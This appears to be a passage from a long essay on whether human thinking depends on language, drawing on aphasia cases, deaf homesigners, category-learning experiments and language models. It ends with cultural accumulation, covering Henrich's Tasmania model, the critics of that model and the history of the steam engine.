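S.A. found 19 of the 25 rules he attempted and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither result differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern, S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26. Those scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, higher than roughly 99% and 96% of their peers. MIT reports that the men, who had lost nearly all their language, could still use gestures or a sketch to communicate the rules they had found.

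The patient evidence comes from only two men. Kean and colleagues explain that such severe aphasia is rare, and that a milder case would be weaker evidence because the patient might be reasoning with whatever language was left. The men may also have been even better at these puzzles before their brains were damaged, so their scores do not rule out that losing language made them worse. Neither man tried the syllogisms, which are made of words, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans. Kean and colleagues want to see nonverbal versions of such tasks.

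A more important limit, which they acknowledge, is that the study does not address whether language helps children acquire logical concepts or learn to reason. Like the engineer whose stroke leaves her calculus intact, S.A. and G.S. had both spoken English for decades before they lost it, so nobody can tell from their scores how they would have reasoned if they had never learned a language.

### Before language, and without it

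Evidence from infants and animals avoids this difficulty, because they have never had language. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence starts with a model of the world. An animal keeps track of its situation, predicts what its actions would do and picks the one with the best expected result. Mice do this without language, with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, and well enough that it is hard to build a good mousetrap. Children also start modelling the world well before they speak, and Tenenbaum thinks this partly explains why they learn language so fast.

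Tenenbaum's experimental evidence comes from adults. He and his colleagues showed people pictures of stacked blocks and asked whether the stacks would fall. People's judgements closely matched the predictions of a program that rebuilt each scene in three dimensions and simulated the next few moments, much as a video game does. In a later experiment, people only read about the blocks. They might read that tall stacks of red blocks stood near the middle of a table and short, mostly red stacks stood at the edge, then judge whether a bump would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. The researchers used a language model to translate the description into code for a simulation, then ran the simulation to make the prediction. Its predictions matched people's answers almost as well as in the version with pictures. Tenenbaum thinks language and thought fit together in roughly this way, with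 words setting up a scene in the mind and a different process working out what will happen in it.

However, a program that agrees with adults about falling blocks is weak evidence about infants, and a mouse's sense of space is very different from logic. Studies of logic in young children also conflict. Kean and colleagues cite one in which infants who could not yet talk seemed to reason by elimination, and another in which children still failed simple versions of this task at two and a half. The children might have failed because they needed some language first, or only because they were too young to cope with the task's other demands.

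Although Tenenbaum is one of the researchers on the Kean study, he also calls language "a medium of thought", useful for long-term planning and problem solving. He seems to mean something weaker than the medium reading. On his account, words help people search their memories for relevant facts and combine pieces of old ideas into a model of a new situation, but people reason with the model in another format. Kean and colleagues allow for this kind of help. They suggest that words, like digits and Venn diagrams, let people set down partial results, and that nobody yet knows whether words do this any better.

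### Adults who seem to need words

Not everyone with aphasia reasons as well as S.A. and G.S. Several studies by Baldo and colleagues (2005–2015) and Duricy and colleagues (2025) linked worse language impairments to worse performance on other mental tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both the language areas and nearby areas with other functions. They think a patient who has lost one ability but kept the other is more informative than one who has lost both.

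This is a good answer to the claim that reasoning requires language. It works less well against the milder claim that most people rely on words when they reason and a few can manage without them. Either that reliance or damage to neighbouring areas would produce the same correlation between language and reasoning, so the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Experimenters have also tried to occupy healthy people's language abilities for a few minutes, for example by having them repeat words while they work on a nonverbal task. If they do worse, the task may depend on words, or they may simply be distracted. Kean and colleagues say that a fair test must also include an equally demanding nonverbal distraction, and that the verbal one must reliably impair performance more. They add that repeating syllables mostly occupies the brain areas for hearing and pronouncing speech,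 not the language network. In their view, many of the experiments fail to meet these standards, and they know of no study that unambiguously shows that people think with words or grammar.

The standards are reasonable, but an experiment that fails to meet them does not settle the question. Kean and colleagues accept that people might use language too briefly for functional MRI to detect, and that electrodes inside the skull might detect it. All the evidence so far is compatible with Lupyan's view that language continues to help adults think, even though they do not think in it.

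### Watumull's objection

Watumull thinks no experiment of this kind could succeed. He relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Some people speak normally but cannot read. We conclude only that they cannot use their knowledge of language in that way, not that they have lost it or that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading. He argues that aphasia might likewise prevent people from using their competence in some ways while it still structures all their thoughts.

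Watumull also responds to the observation that many people report no inner voice. The philosopher Karl Popper filled his manuscripts with corrections, while his friend Bertrand Russell could write page after page without a correction. Popper guessed that Russell considered and rejected as many wordings as he did, only faster and perhaps without noticing. Watumull concludes that people can have inner speech without ever hearing it.

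S.A. and G.S. are a harder case than people who cannot read. They had severe trouble with grammar in both understanding and producing sentences, so if their competence had survived, it was little use for language itself but fully available for number puzzles. Watumull can say it survived because he defines language very broadly, as a set of procedures with no content of their own that can combine words, musical notes or numbers. He calls the result "effectively a 'language of thought'". By that definition, the men were using language when they worked out that a rule reversed the digits.

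By then the disagreement is mostly about what to call "language". Kean and colleagues also suspect that people reason by combining symbols in a structured code, which they too call a language of thought. They deny only that the code is English or any other language that people speak. Fedorenko's 2024 paper briefly defines both "language" and "thought", though Watumull complains that it doesn't. It defines language as whatever lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world together with reasoning about it. These definitions are more useful here than treating language as a set of procedures that every human is born with. Nobody can pass on such procedures, but people do pass on words and texts to each other, and developers train machines on them.

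### A channel that suits its users

This evidence counts against the medium reading but not against the channel reading, which Fedorenko and colleagues accept. They see language as a tool for passing on culture, one that "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought.

Fedorenko and colleagues also look for signs that communication has shaped the world's languages. Words in a sentence depend on each other, as "five" depends on "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", and people find a sentence harder when the dependent words are further apart. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese order, compared with 20 and 22 in two orders that languages rarely use. In many languages, real sentences have shorter distances than the same sentences with their words shuffled. Fedorenko and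 colleagues also see ambiguity as a sign of communication, because a speaker can save effort by reusing short words and letting the listener work out the meaning from the context. Chomsky took ambiguity as a sign that language is for thinking, since it gets in the way of communication, but they answer that thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the people who have them.

Short distances would also help someone talking to herself, and Fedorenko and colleagues admit that not all of these features are unique predictions of their view. But the channel reading requires only that people get much of their know-how through language, not that language be perfectly designed for communication. The patients S.A. and G.S. are a small example. They solved puzzles written in numerals, which they must have learned from other people and could still use after losing most of their language.

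### Does it follow that language models cannot think?

In November 2025, Benjamin Riley applied this research to AI in an essay for The Verge. His central argument, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Can't Think*, is that neuroscience shows human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect better models of language to match human intelligence. According to Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Riley relied on the scans and the aphasia cases and concluded that language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language".

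The conclusion also requires the premise that a machine trained on language can learn only what the brain's language network does. Suppose a text shows 5 7 becoming 7 5 7 and 6 8 becoming 8 6 8, then gives 8 4 2 and prints the answer on the next page. A person would work out the answer mainly with the multiple demand network, and a language model in training has to predict the same answer. People use their whole brains to write such texts, and the texts contain the results of that thinking. Whether an artificial network can learn to produce those results by some process of its own depends on the network and its training, not on the layout of the human brain.

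The blogger rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, makes a similar objection, starting from the word "reflects". If language reflects thought, it must carry some of the structure of thought, and the output of one system can hold information about another even if the two are separate in the brain. This is correct, but it only shows that language holds some information about thought. Language can still leave a lot out, and a model might pick up the wording of an argument without being able to construct a new one.

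Riley also observed that a person who loses language can still think, while a language model without language has nothing left. rollofthedice2 replied that a brain without neural activity has nothing left either. The comparison shows that people and language models are built differently, which nobody disputes.

In a follow-up post, Riley came closer to supplying the missing premise. He argued that intelligence is a fuzzy idea, so the human brain is the best standard we have for judging AI, especially as artificial neural networks began as attempts to imitate it. If he is right, evidence that language models work differently from brains should count against them. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no procesan el significado como el cerebro humano* (2026) reports such evidence from an experiment by Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, who scanned 30 people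 reading 108 sentences and compared their brain activity with the internal states of eight language models. Some of the sentences used almost the same words but swapped who did what to whom. All eight models treated the swapped sentences as more alike than people did, and a model built to represent these roles explicitly matched the brain data better.

Yet S.A. and G.S. had similar trouble telling who had splashed whom, and they reasoned well. If a person can handle roles in sentences poorly and still think, it is hard to see why the same weakness would show that a machine cannot. According to the researchers, the models could also identify grammatical structure when asked to, but they did not combine it with word meanings the way a brain does.

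Riley's argument is stronger if the claim is only that fluent language is not evidence of thinking. The people who speak well but reason poorly support that claim, and Tenenbaum applies it to machines. Even GPT-2, a small and very old model, can predict how the human language network responds to sentences, though it was poor at logic and at reasoning about causes. The gap between language and reasoning remained in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on one of the hardest American school mathematics contests but less than 75% on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. The model can do some mathematics, but these uneven results suggest that it did not learn the subject as a child does. Tenenbaum doubts that making language models bigger is the best route to human-like intelligence but calls it "a bet worth pursuing", a much more cautious position than Riley's.

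The argument applies at most to systems that learn only by predicting text, and many newer models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Nautilus reports that ChatGPT supplied the main step in solving Erdős Problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that had been open for 60 years. Riley had said that an AI system might remix existing knowledge but would never do more. Either this was wrong, or remixing can produce new mathematics and so is close to what premise 5 requires. The argument also does not cover combined systems like Tenenbaum's, in which a language model reads the problem and passes it to a simulation.

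Riley could still define thinking as only a process like ours. Salvaggio makes a related argument against functionalism, the theory that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He warns that when people use the word "intelligence", they tend to assume a humanlike process behind results that a machine may have reached in some other way. This is a reasonable worry about how people talk about AI, but it is no reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular problem.

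Riley also pointed to tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, and this premise would support Riley's argument better than the neuroscience does. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that science depends on tacit knowledge too. They draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. The physicists had relied largely on tacit knowledge, which they had picked up mostly by talking within a small circle of experts. A model trained on published papers would have the fringe paper in its training data alongside the others, but not those conversations.

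## What learning a language adds to a mind

S.A. and G.S. may have needed language to develop the reasoning abilities they kept after losing it.

Lupyan et al. argue for roughly this view. They regard a vocabulary as a stock of abstractions that other people have already found. Seven apples, seven days and seven knocks on a door have almost nothing in common except their number, which the word "seven" picks out. A child picks up thousands of such ideas while learning to talk. Everyone who speaks the language learns the same categories and can combine them in new ways. The words are therefore part of the inheritance in premise 1, and people learn them so early that the result is easy to mistake for natural ability.

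Lupyan et al. also respond to the evidence from brain scans. They think that as people become fluent, the handling of sounds and grammar becomes specialised and separates from other kinds of thinking. Scans of adults would then show language as separate from other abilities even if it had shaped them. A language model probably uses one internal mechanism to make verbs agree with nouns and another to diagnose patients, but it would be a mistake to conclude that its diagnoses are independent of language. This is a good argument, but it shows only that the scans don't settle the question. Better evidence would come from people who grew up with less language than usual.

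### Counting without number words

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never had access to a sign language. Researchers call such people homesigners because they communicate in gestures they made up themselves. The four did as well as hearing siblings and friends on tests of picturing rotated objects. They had jobs, earned money and spent time with hearing friends. They are a better test of whether exact number depends on language than the Pirahã of the Amazon, who lack exact number words but may also have little use for exact numbers.

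The homesigners looked at cards showing up to 20 objects and held up fingers to say how many there were. They were always right for one, two or three objects. For larger sets they were usually close, but exactly right only 44% of the time, even when they could take as long as they wanted. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. In other tasks they had to lay out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or return the same number of knocks on a fist. For numbers above three, they got 33% right, compared with 91% for four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and 94% for two deaf users of American Sign Language.

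The hearing adults had no schooling either, so a lack of schooling cannot explain the gap. Neither can deafness or confusing instructions, because the experimenter used the same gestures with the deaf signers. The study is very small, with only ten people, but the difference is large.

The homesigners did know that a set has an exact size. When the experimenter took an object out of a box or doubled the number inside, they always changed their answer, and when she only stirred the objects, they almost always kept it. But they lacked a reliable way to find the number. In another version of the card task, people saw each card for only a second or two, too briefly to count, and a lifetime of speaking Spanish hardly helped. The hearing adults got 34% of the larger sets right, and the homesigners got 31%.

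So the number words seem to have worked more like a tool that people keep using than like a temporary support for building a new ability. The hearing adults showed no sharper sense of quantity than the homesigners, but they knew a procedure and needed it each time. Spaepen and colleagues also leave open whether the procedure has to be verbal. Tallies, written numerals or an abacus might also work, and if so, the channel reading would be enough to explain the result.

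A study of deaf children hints that early access to language affects even the ability to keep track of two or three objects. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) tested 153 children in the United States, aged three to seven, with a wooden elephant. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into its head, two rolled out of the trunk, and the child had to say whether one was stuck. Babies, monkeys and even fish can keep track of that few objects, so the researchers expected language to make no difference. But children who had had full access to a spoken or signed language from birth had about 2.6 times the other children's odds of getting both trials right. The other children's parents had less education and lower-status jobs on average. The researchers adjusted for this, but two trials per child are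 weak evidence for such a surprising conclusion.

### Learning that other people can be wrong

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) asked whether homesigners could predict what someone with a false belief would do. They compared four homesigners with eight hearing Nicaraguans with little or no schooling. They also tested six deaf adults from the group that created Nicaraguan Sign Language, which began at a special school in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

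Each participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose four, and then discovered that those four were ceramic fakes. Next, someone who had supposedly not seen any of this came in, and the participant could win money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A similar test used a matchbox with a key inside. These are the numbers who correctly predicted the newcomer's mistake:

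| | Cookies | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners expected the newcomer to go for the two real cookies, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. But they had no trouble saying what a person on the other side of a table could see. They had apparently learned from a lifetime of watching people that others see different things, but not that others can be mistaken.

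However, half of the Spanish speakers also failed the cookie test, even though they had heard Spanish from birth. The experiment is weak evidence by itself, because if language made no difference, four people picked at random from these twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers would still all have failed about one time in seven.

Larger studies support the same conclusion. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews research comparing deaf children from signing families with deaf children from hearing families, who usually learn to sign later. Both groups are deaf, so deafness cannot explain a difference between them. In a study by Peterson and Siegal, the children with signing relatives passed an average of 2.73 out of three false-belief tests, and the late signers passed 1.44. Hearing children about half their age passed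 2.52. In Nicaragua, 10 of 11 people who had learned to sign before age ten passed a picture-based test, compared with 4 of 11 who had learned after twelve.

The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* argues that false-belief tests rely on language and measure only part of understanding other minds. The late learners in Nicaragua support the second point, because when they retold a cartoon they could describe what the characters had in mind, although they often left out ignorance and deception. But the wording of the tests cannot be the whole problem. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children with delayed language are late to pass even tests that use as few words as possible. Meristo and Surian also describe an experiment that tracked the eye movements of ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, who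 were nearly two on average. The hearing toddlers did better than the deaf toddlers when a character held a false belief, but not when the belief was true.

Besides vocabulary and grammar, late signers miss years of conversation in which other children hear what people think and why. Lupyan et al. suspect that this is how language helps, since the main way to find out what people are thinking is to have them say so. If so, language acts as a channel that supplies evidence about minds. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* adds that late exposure to language often leads to behavioural problems and mental illness, which could lower scores on almost any test.

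School also seems to matter, even for children who have signed from birth. In a study of Estonian and Swedish children, native signers at bilingual schools averaged 6.59 out of 8 on tests about other minds, about the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught only through speech averaged 4.46.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, avoid some of these problems by testing the same adult and adolescent signers in Nicaragua over two years. Those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. They conclude that language drives this improvement, over and above social experience. But someone whose signing improves probably also has more and better conversations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the language itself from the effect of those conversations. This hardly matters for premise 2, because both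 are communication.

Understanding false beliefs is still the best case for the view that language builds abilities which later work without it. Lupyan et al. note that adults who lose language through aphasia show no pronounced loss of this ability, whereas people who never had a full language struggle to develop it. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* reports brain scans of twelve deaf children who first met American Sign Language late, some as late as age seven. A region on the right side of the brain that specialises in other people's thoughts was less specialised in these children than in children of the same age who had signed from birth. It resembled the same region in younger children with about as many years of language. The region may have needed language to develop even if it works separately from the language network in adults.

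### Do names make categories easier to learn?

Researchers cannot deliberately deprive people of language, but they can give some people a name for something and withhold it from others. In an experiment reported in *Language is not Just for Talking* (Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, 2007), people learned which "aliens" to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, everyone found out whether they were right, and some then also got a nonsense name for that type of alien. The name added no information, yet those who got it learned faster. Learning something nonverbal about each type did not help.

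Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, repeated the study and did not find the advantage. FORRT's replication database entry, *Language is not Just for Talking*, lists no other attempt. The original result should no longer count for much, though one failed replication does not show that it was a fluke. Names might also help in some cases and hurt in others. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computer model in which hearing a name leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the expectation fits the category and slows it down otherwise.

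A related effect looks stronger. Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, found that people learn a category more easily when its features are easy to name. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports the same for 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six, using easy-to-name colours such as red and hard-to-name ones such as mauve. The advantage was large for adults, at about one standard deviation, and a little over half that for the children by the end of training. A learner who has the word can try out a rule such as "the red ones" and remember it.

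Red is also more familiar than mauve, which alone might make it easier to work with. But the children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the difficult colours, and Zettersten and Lupyan got similar results with shapes in *Using Language to Discover Categories*. As with counting, the word helps while someone is using it. The experiments therefore fit the view that language continues to help adults think, but they are not evidence that it permanently changes how people reason.

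### Language models as an experiment

Lupyan et al. treat language models as evidence about people because developers can choose exactly what a model experiences, which psychologists may not do with a child. The networks begin with no special machinery for language. Before training, they cannot work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and learning to handle "Mary loves John" need not enable them to handle "John loves Mary". The models acquire these abilities by learning a language, although researchers had often thought that a learner needed them first. They also pick up skills that nobody programmed, such as summarising documents and diagnosing patients.

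This is strong evidence that text contains enough information for a large enough learner to acquire these skills. It does not show that language is the only source, or that children learn in the same way, especially as the models see far more text than any child hears. To find out whether language is special, researchers would need to give nonverbal versions of the same tests to networks that learn from language and to networks that learn only from other data, such as silent video. Lupyan et al. expect the networks without language to match the intelligence of other animals, but to struggle with analogies, with other people's beliefs and with learning skills unrelated to survival.

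A fair comparison would be hard to make. A video of a carpenter at work contains no words but a lot of culture, so a network that learned carpentry from it would show that learning can happen without language, but not that it can happen without communication. A third network, trained only on scenes without people, would help separate the effects of language from those of communication. The networks would also need similar amounts of useful information, and there is no agreed way to measure that across text and video.

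In their January 2026 paper, Lupyan et al. had a prediction but no result, and nobody seems to have run the full comparison since, though there are partial versions. The type of network behind language models can also learn to classify images, so it is not suited only to words. Adding language to the training of image networks makes their internal representations much more like those of people, but this doesn't show that language makes the networks better at solving problems.

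### Writing out the steps

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token it produces. To give 47 × 36 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can read both results back and only has to add them to get 1,692. Developers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Lupyan et al. compare it to inner speech and point out that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all, without any extra training on nonlinguistic material.

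Writing out the steps lets a model do more calculation, because each new token brings another pass through the network. It also gives the model somewhere to keep partial results, though digits alone would be enough for that. Finally, it lets the model follow methods it learned from people's written explanations, including how to doubt an answer and check it. Only the last of these has much to do with language, so the benefit of writing out steps doesn't prove that the models think in language.

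One way to separate these benefits is to remove the words. A network can feed its internal activity, a long list of numbers, straight back in as its next input instead of first turning it into a word. It still gets extra calculation and somewhere to store results, and the list can keep several options open where a word would commit the model to one. Small experimental models that work this way have done well on puzzles that require searching many possible paths, but worse than models that reason in writing on school arithmetic problems. So a model does not always need words to reason through several steps, though reasoning in words often works better.

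Developers may start training such models on written solutions, then replace the written steps with internal ones, a few at a time. The resulting network reasons without language, but it learned to do so from language. The developmental reading proposes the same for people, although the comparison is only an analogy, since the developers designed the training to work that way.

### The opposite conclusion

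The same models can also serve as evidence against the importance of culture. If human intelligence came mostly from inherited knowledge, a machine that had read most of what people have written should have been about as capable as a person. Models trained mainly to predict text knew more facts than anyone alive, yet they lacked many abilities that ordinary people have. Those abilities may have other sources, such as larger brains, hands suited to using tools or practice at solving problems. On this view, the progress from reinforcement learning is further evidence, because it came from practice rather than more reading.

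Those who credit culture for intelligence reply that making networks larger works only if the training text grows too, and that culture produced that text. They add that models trained by reinforcement learning were first trained on many examples of people reasoning. This is true, but it doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from those examples and how much from reinforcement learning.

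The argument refutes the view that exposure to culture is enough. Premise 1 does not depend on that view, at least once it includes the considerable ability needed to absorb an inheritance. The argument is much less useful for estimating how much culture contributes to human intelligence. Text leaves out what people teach only by demonstration, such as how to break flint, and a language model differs from a person in many other ways. The argument also depends on which model one considers, and the models that made it persuasive are now old.

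Homesigners are deaf people with almost no access to a shared language. They earn a living and invent gesture systems with some of the grammatical structure of full languages, so people can evidently do a great deal without a conventional language. But homesigners still have access to culture, because they grow up among people who use tools and money, whom they can watch and, to a limited extent, ask for help.

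## How small improvements add up in human invention

The tools and money that homesigners learn to use have long histories. According to premise 3, people built up this inheritance in small steps.

In Henrich and Muthukrishna's account of the collective brain, the parts of an invention are usually already in circulation, and somebody eventually combines them, often with some luck. Others copy the result and make small improvements, and the better versions spread. A large population has more people who might discover something useful and more who will remember it, so the same person will seem more inventive there than in a small village. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further, arguing that an innovation doesn't need a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron.

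The same paper holds that people can make gradual improvements with only a partial grasp of how things work, but that big leaps usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas. Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, compare this difference to mutation and recombination in genetics. Mutation makes a small change to one design, while recombination joins parts of different designs and can produce something very different from any of them.

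### The ancestors of the steam engine

In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin showed that steam could move a piston. When steam in a cylinder cools and turns back into water, it leaves a partial vacuum, and the air outside pushes the piston in. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump without a piston in 1698. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, joined a boiler and a piston to a rocking beam that pumped water out of a coal mine. At first he cooled the steam by running cold water around the outside of the cylinder, which was slow. By one early account, a soldered repair then melted and let cold water into the cylinder, and the steam condensed so violently that the piston broke its chain. After that, Newcomen sprayed cold water directly into the cylinder.

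Around 1770 John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine by testing different proportions. James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, had been repairing a model of the engine and wondered why it used so much steam. He worked out that every stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it, so most of the steam went into warming metal. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He needed about ten more years to produce a good full-sized engine, partly because nobody could make a cylinder round enough until John Wilkinson invented a better machine for boring cannon.

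Luck, borrowing and gradual improvement all contributed to Watt's steam engine, as Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect, but so did Watt's reasoning about where the heat went in Newcomen's engine. His engine differs from Newcomen's mainly by one extra vessel, which makes the step look small, yet people had run Newcomen engines for half a century without adding one.

### Why a skill can fade in a small group

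Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled part of the collective-brain account mathematically. Suppose *N* people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and all try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most make worse nets than the person they copied, but a few make better ones because they made a lucky mistake or tried something new.

Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. The most common result is α below the skill of the person they copied, so α measures the loss in copying. β measures how spread out the results are.

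Whether average skill rises or falls depends on a gain and a loss:

- The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. In a group of *N* people whose skills follow this curve, the best is typically β ln *N* above the average.
- The loss comes from copying badly. The average learner ends up α − βε below the best person, where ε is about 0.577. The βε is there because the long upper tail pulls the average above the most common result.

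Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill in one generation:

Δ*z̄* = β ln *N* − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill improves only if this is above zero, which means that *N* must be larger than a threshold:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α is seven times β, the threshold is exp(7 − 0.577), or about 616 learners. It rises to about 1,674 at eight times β and about 4,550 at nine. Each step up in difficulty requires about 2.7 times as many learners. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

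| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, but they get worse at the harder one. Someone may still occasionally make a superb net, but the next generation's copies will mostly be poor, and too few people are copying it for one of them to match the original. Henrich expects the decline to stop once people have settled for techniques that are easier to copy.

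Variety among the learners' copies helps, because β multiplies the positive part of the formula. If every learner misunderstood the master in the same way, there would be no unusually good copies to choose from.

Henrich attributes the good copies mostly to lucky errors and occasional experiments, but his equations don't depend on this. A learner who understands why a knot holds will probably lose less in copying, which lowers α, and one who has ideas about better knots will add to β. The model therefore doesn't determine how much of the improvement comes from thinking. Henrich also hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by experiment. Without such estimates, 616 and 1,674 only illustrate how the model behaves and can't be used as estimates of how many people it takes to keep making nets.

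### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People reached it from Australia about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians, 200 km to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several sorts of net. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after that, although stone tools became somewhat finer.

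Henrich starts from the archaeologist Rhys Jones's estimate that about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans came. He leaves out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, which gives roughly 800 learners per skill. By his formula, that is enough for the easier skill in the table but not for the harder one, so simple tools could improve while complicated ones disappeared.

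He also doesn't think the cold climate explains the difference. The Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but harsher place, yet they made bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. They were more numerous than the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with the mainland.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject nearly all of this. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They add that the Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. He also accepts that one of the supposed losses, fishing,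 is uncertain, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Tasmania is poor evidence for either side when they disagree even about whether the boats were any good.

Another objection is that people don't always copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies where children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones if everyone learns only from a parent or follows the majority.

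Henrich had covered part of this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fifth of the time and their parents otherwise, average skill changes a fifth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies anyone but their parents. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to the critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, adds that people in such societies typically learn from a parent first and then switch if they see someone do better. This seems the more realistic assumption, at least for hunting or net-making, where it is easy to see who succeeds.

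Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, explain that the choice of teacher strongly affects how fast a better technique spreads. If children learn only from their parents, the technique spreads only as fast as the families who use it outgrow other families. If learners can pick from many teachers, it can spread in far less than a lifetime.

### Counting the right people

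Vaesen and colleagues' stronger argument comes from comparisons between societies. They found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for how elaborate a society's tools were. Only two supported population size. Four of the others found that only how risky the environment was mattered, presumably because people who may run out of food need more specialised equipment.

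The exceptions were studies of food producers. One compared ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) report that larger populations had richer toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. Vaesen and colleagues suspect that specialisation explains this. Larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get more practice, so a village might have better metalwork even though fewer people learn the craft. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* also argues that data from hunter-gatherers plainly contradict models like Henrich's.

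Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used the wrong measure of population. They counted the people in one group, but the model depends on how many people share knowledge, and neighbouring groups may learn from each other all the time. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* traces this idea to genetics, where researchers have long known that a headcount is usually the wrong number for such calculations.

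*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the error could be. In its simulation, people occasionally invent tools and groups occasionally lose them. An isolated group of 200 ends up with about 40 tools. If it has a neighbouring group of 400, and one person crosses between them every few hundred time steps, it ends up with about 135. An isolated group would need about 370 people to have that many. The neighbours lack about 55 of those tools, so the smaller group does not become a copy of the larger one.

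This defence is reasonable, but if contacts too rare for archaeologists to detect can triple a toolkit, almost any negative result can be explained away. Ben-Oren and colleagues admit that such contacts would be very hard to control for, and suggest studying groups isolated enough for the effect of a visit to wear off. Until someone does that on a large scale, population size remains a plausible but unproven influence on past technology.

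Premise 3 does not depend on whether population size drives these changes. Vaesen and colleagues doubt that it does, but they do not dispute that techniques build up. Even if scarcity drives the changes, people may still have improved their harpoons one modification at a time.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown contacts. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which a group's size affected how much skill and know-how it accumulated, and some in which small groups lost skills, as the Tasmanians supposedly did.

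But larger groups do not always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, defend an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing planes from earlier participants. Those who could see more planes had better ones to learn from, but their own planes did not improve more over the generations. Martens had suggested that larger groups would have done better if people could tell whom to copy, as they often can outside a laboratory. Fay and colleagues find this plausible but want more evidence. The result fits Henrich's model, in which the gain from a large group depends on learners finding and copying its best member.

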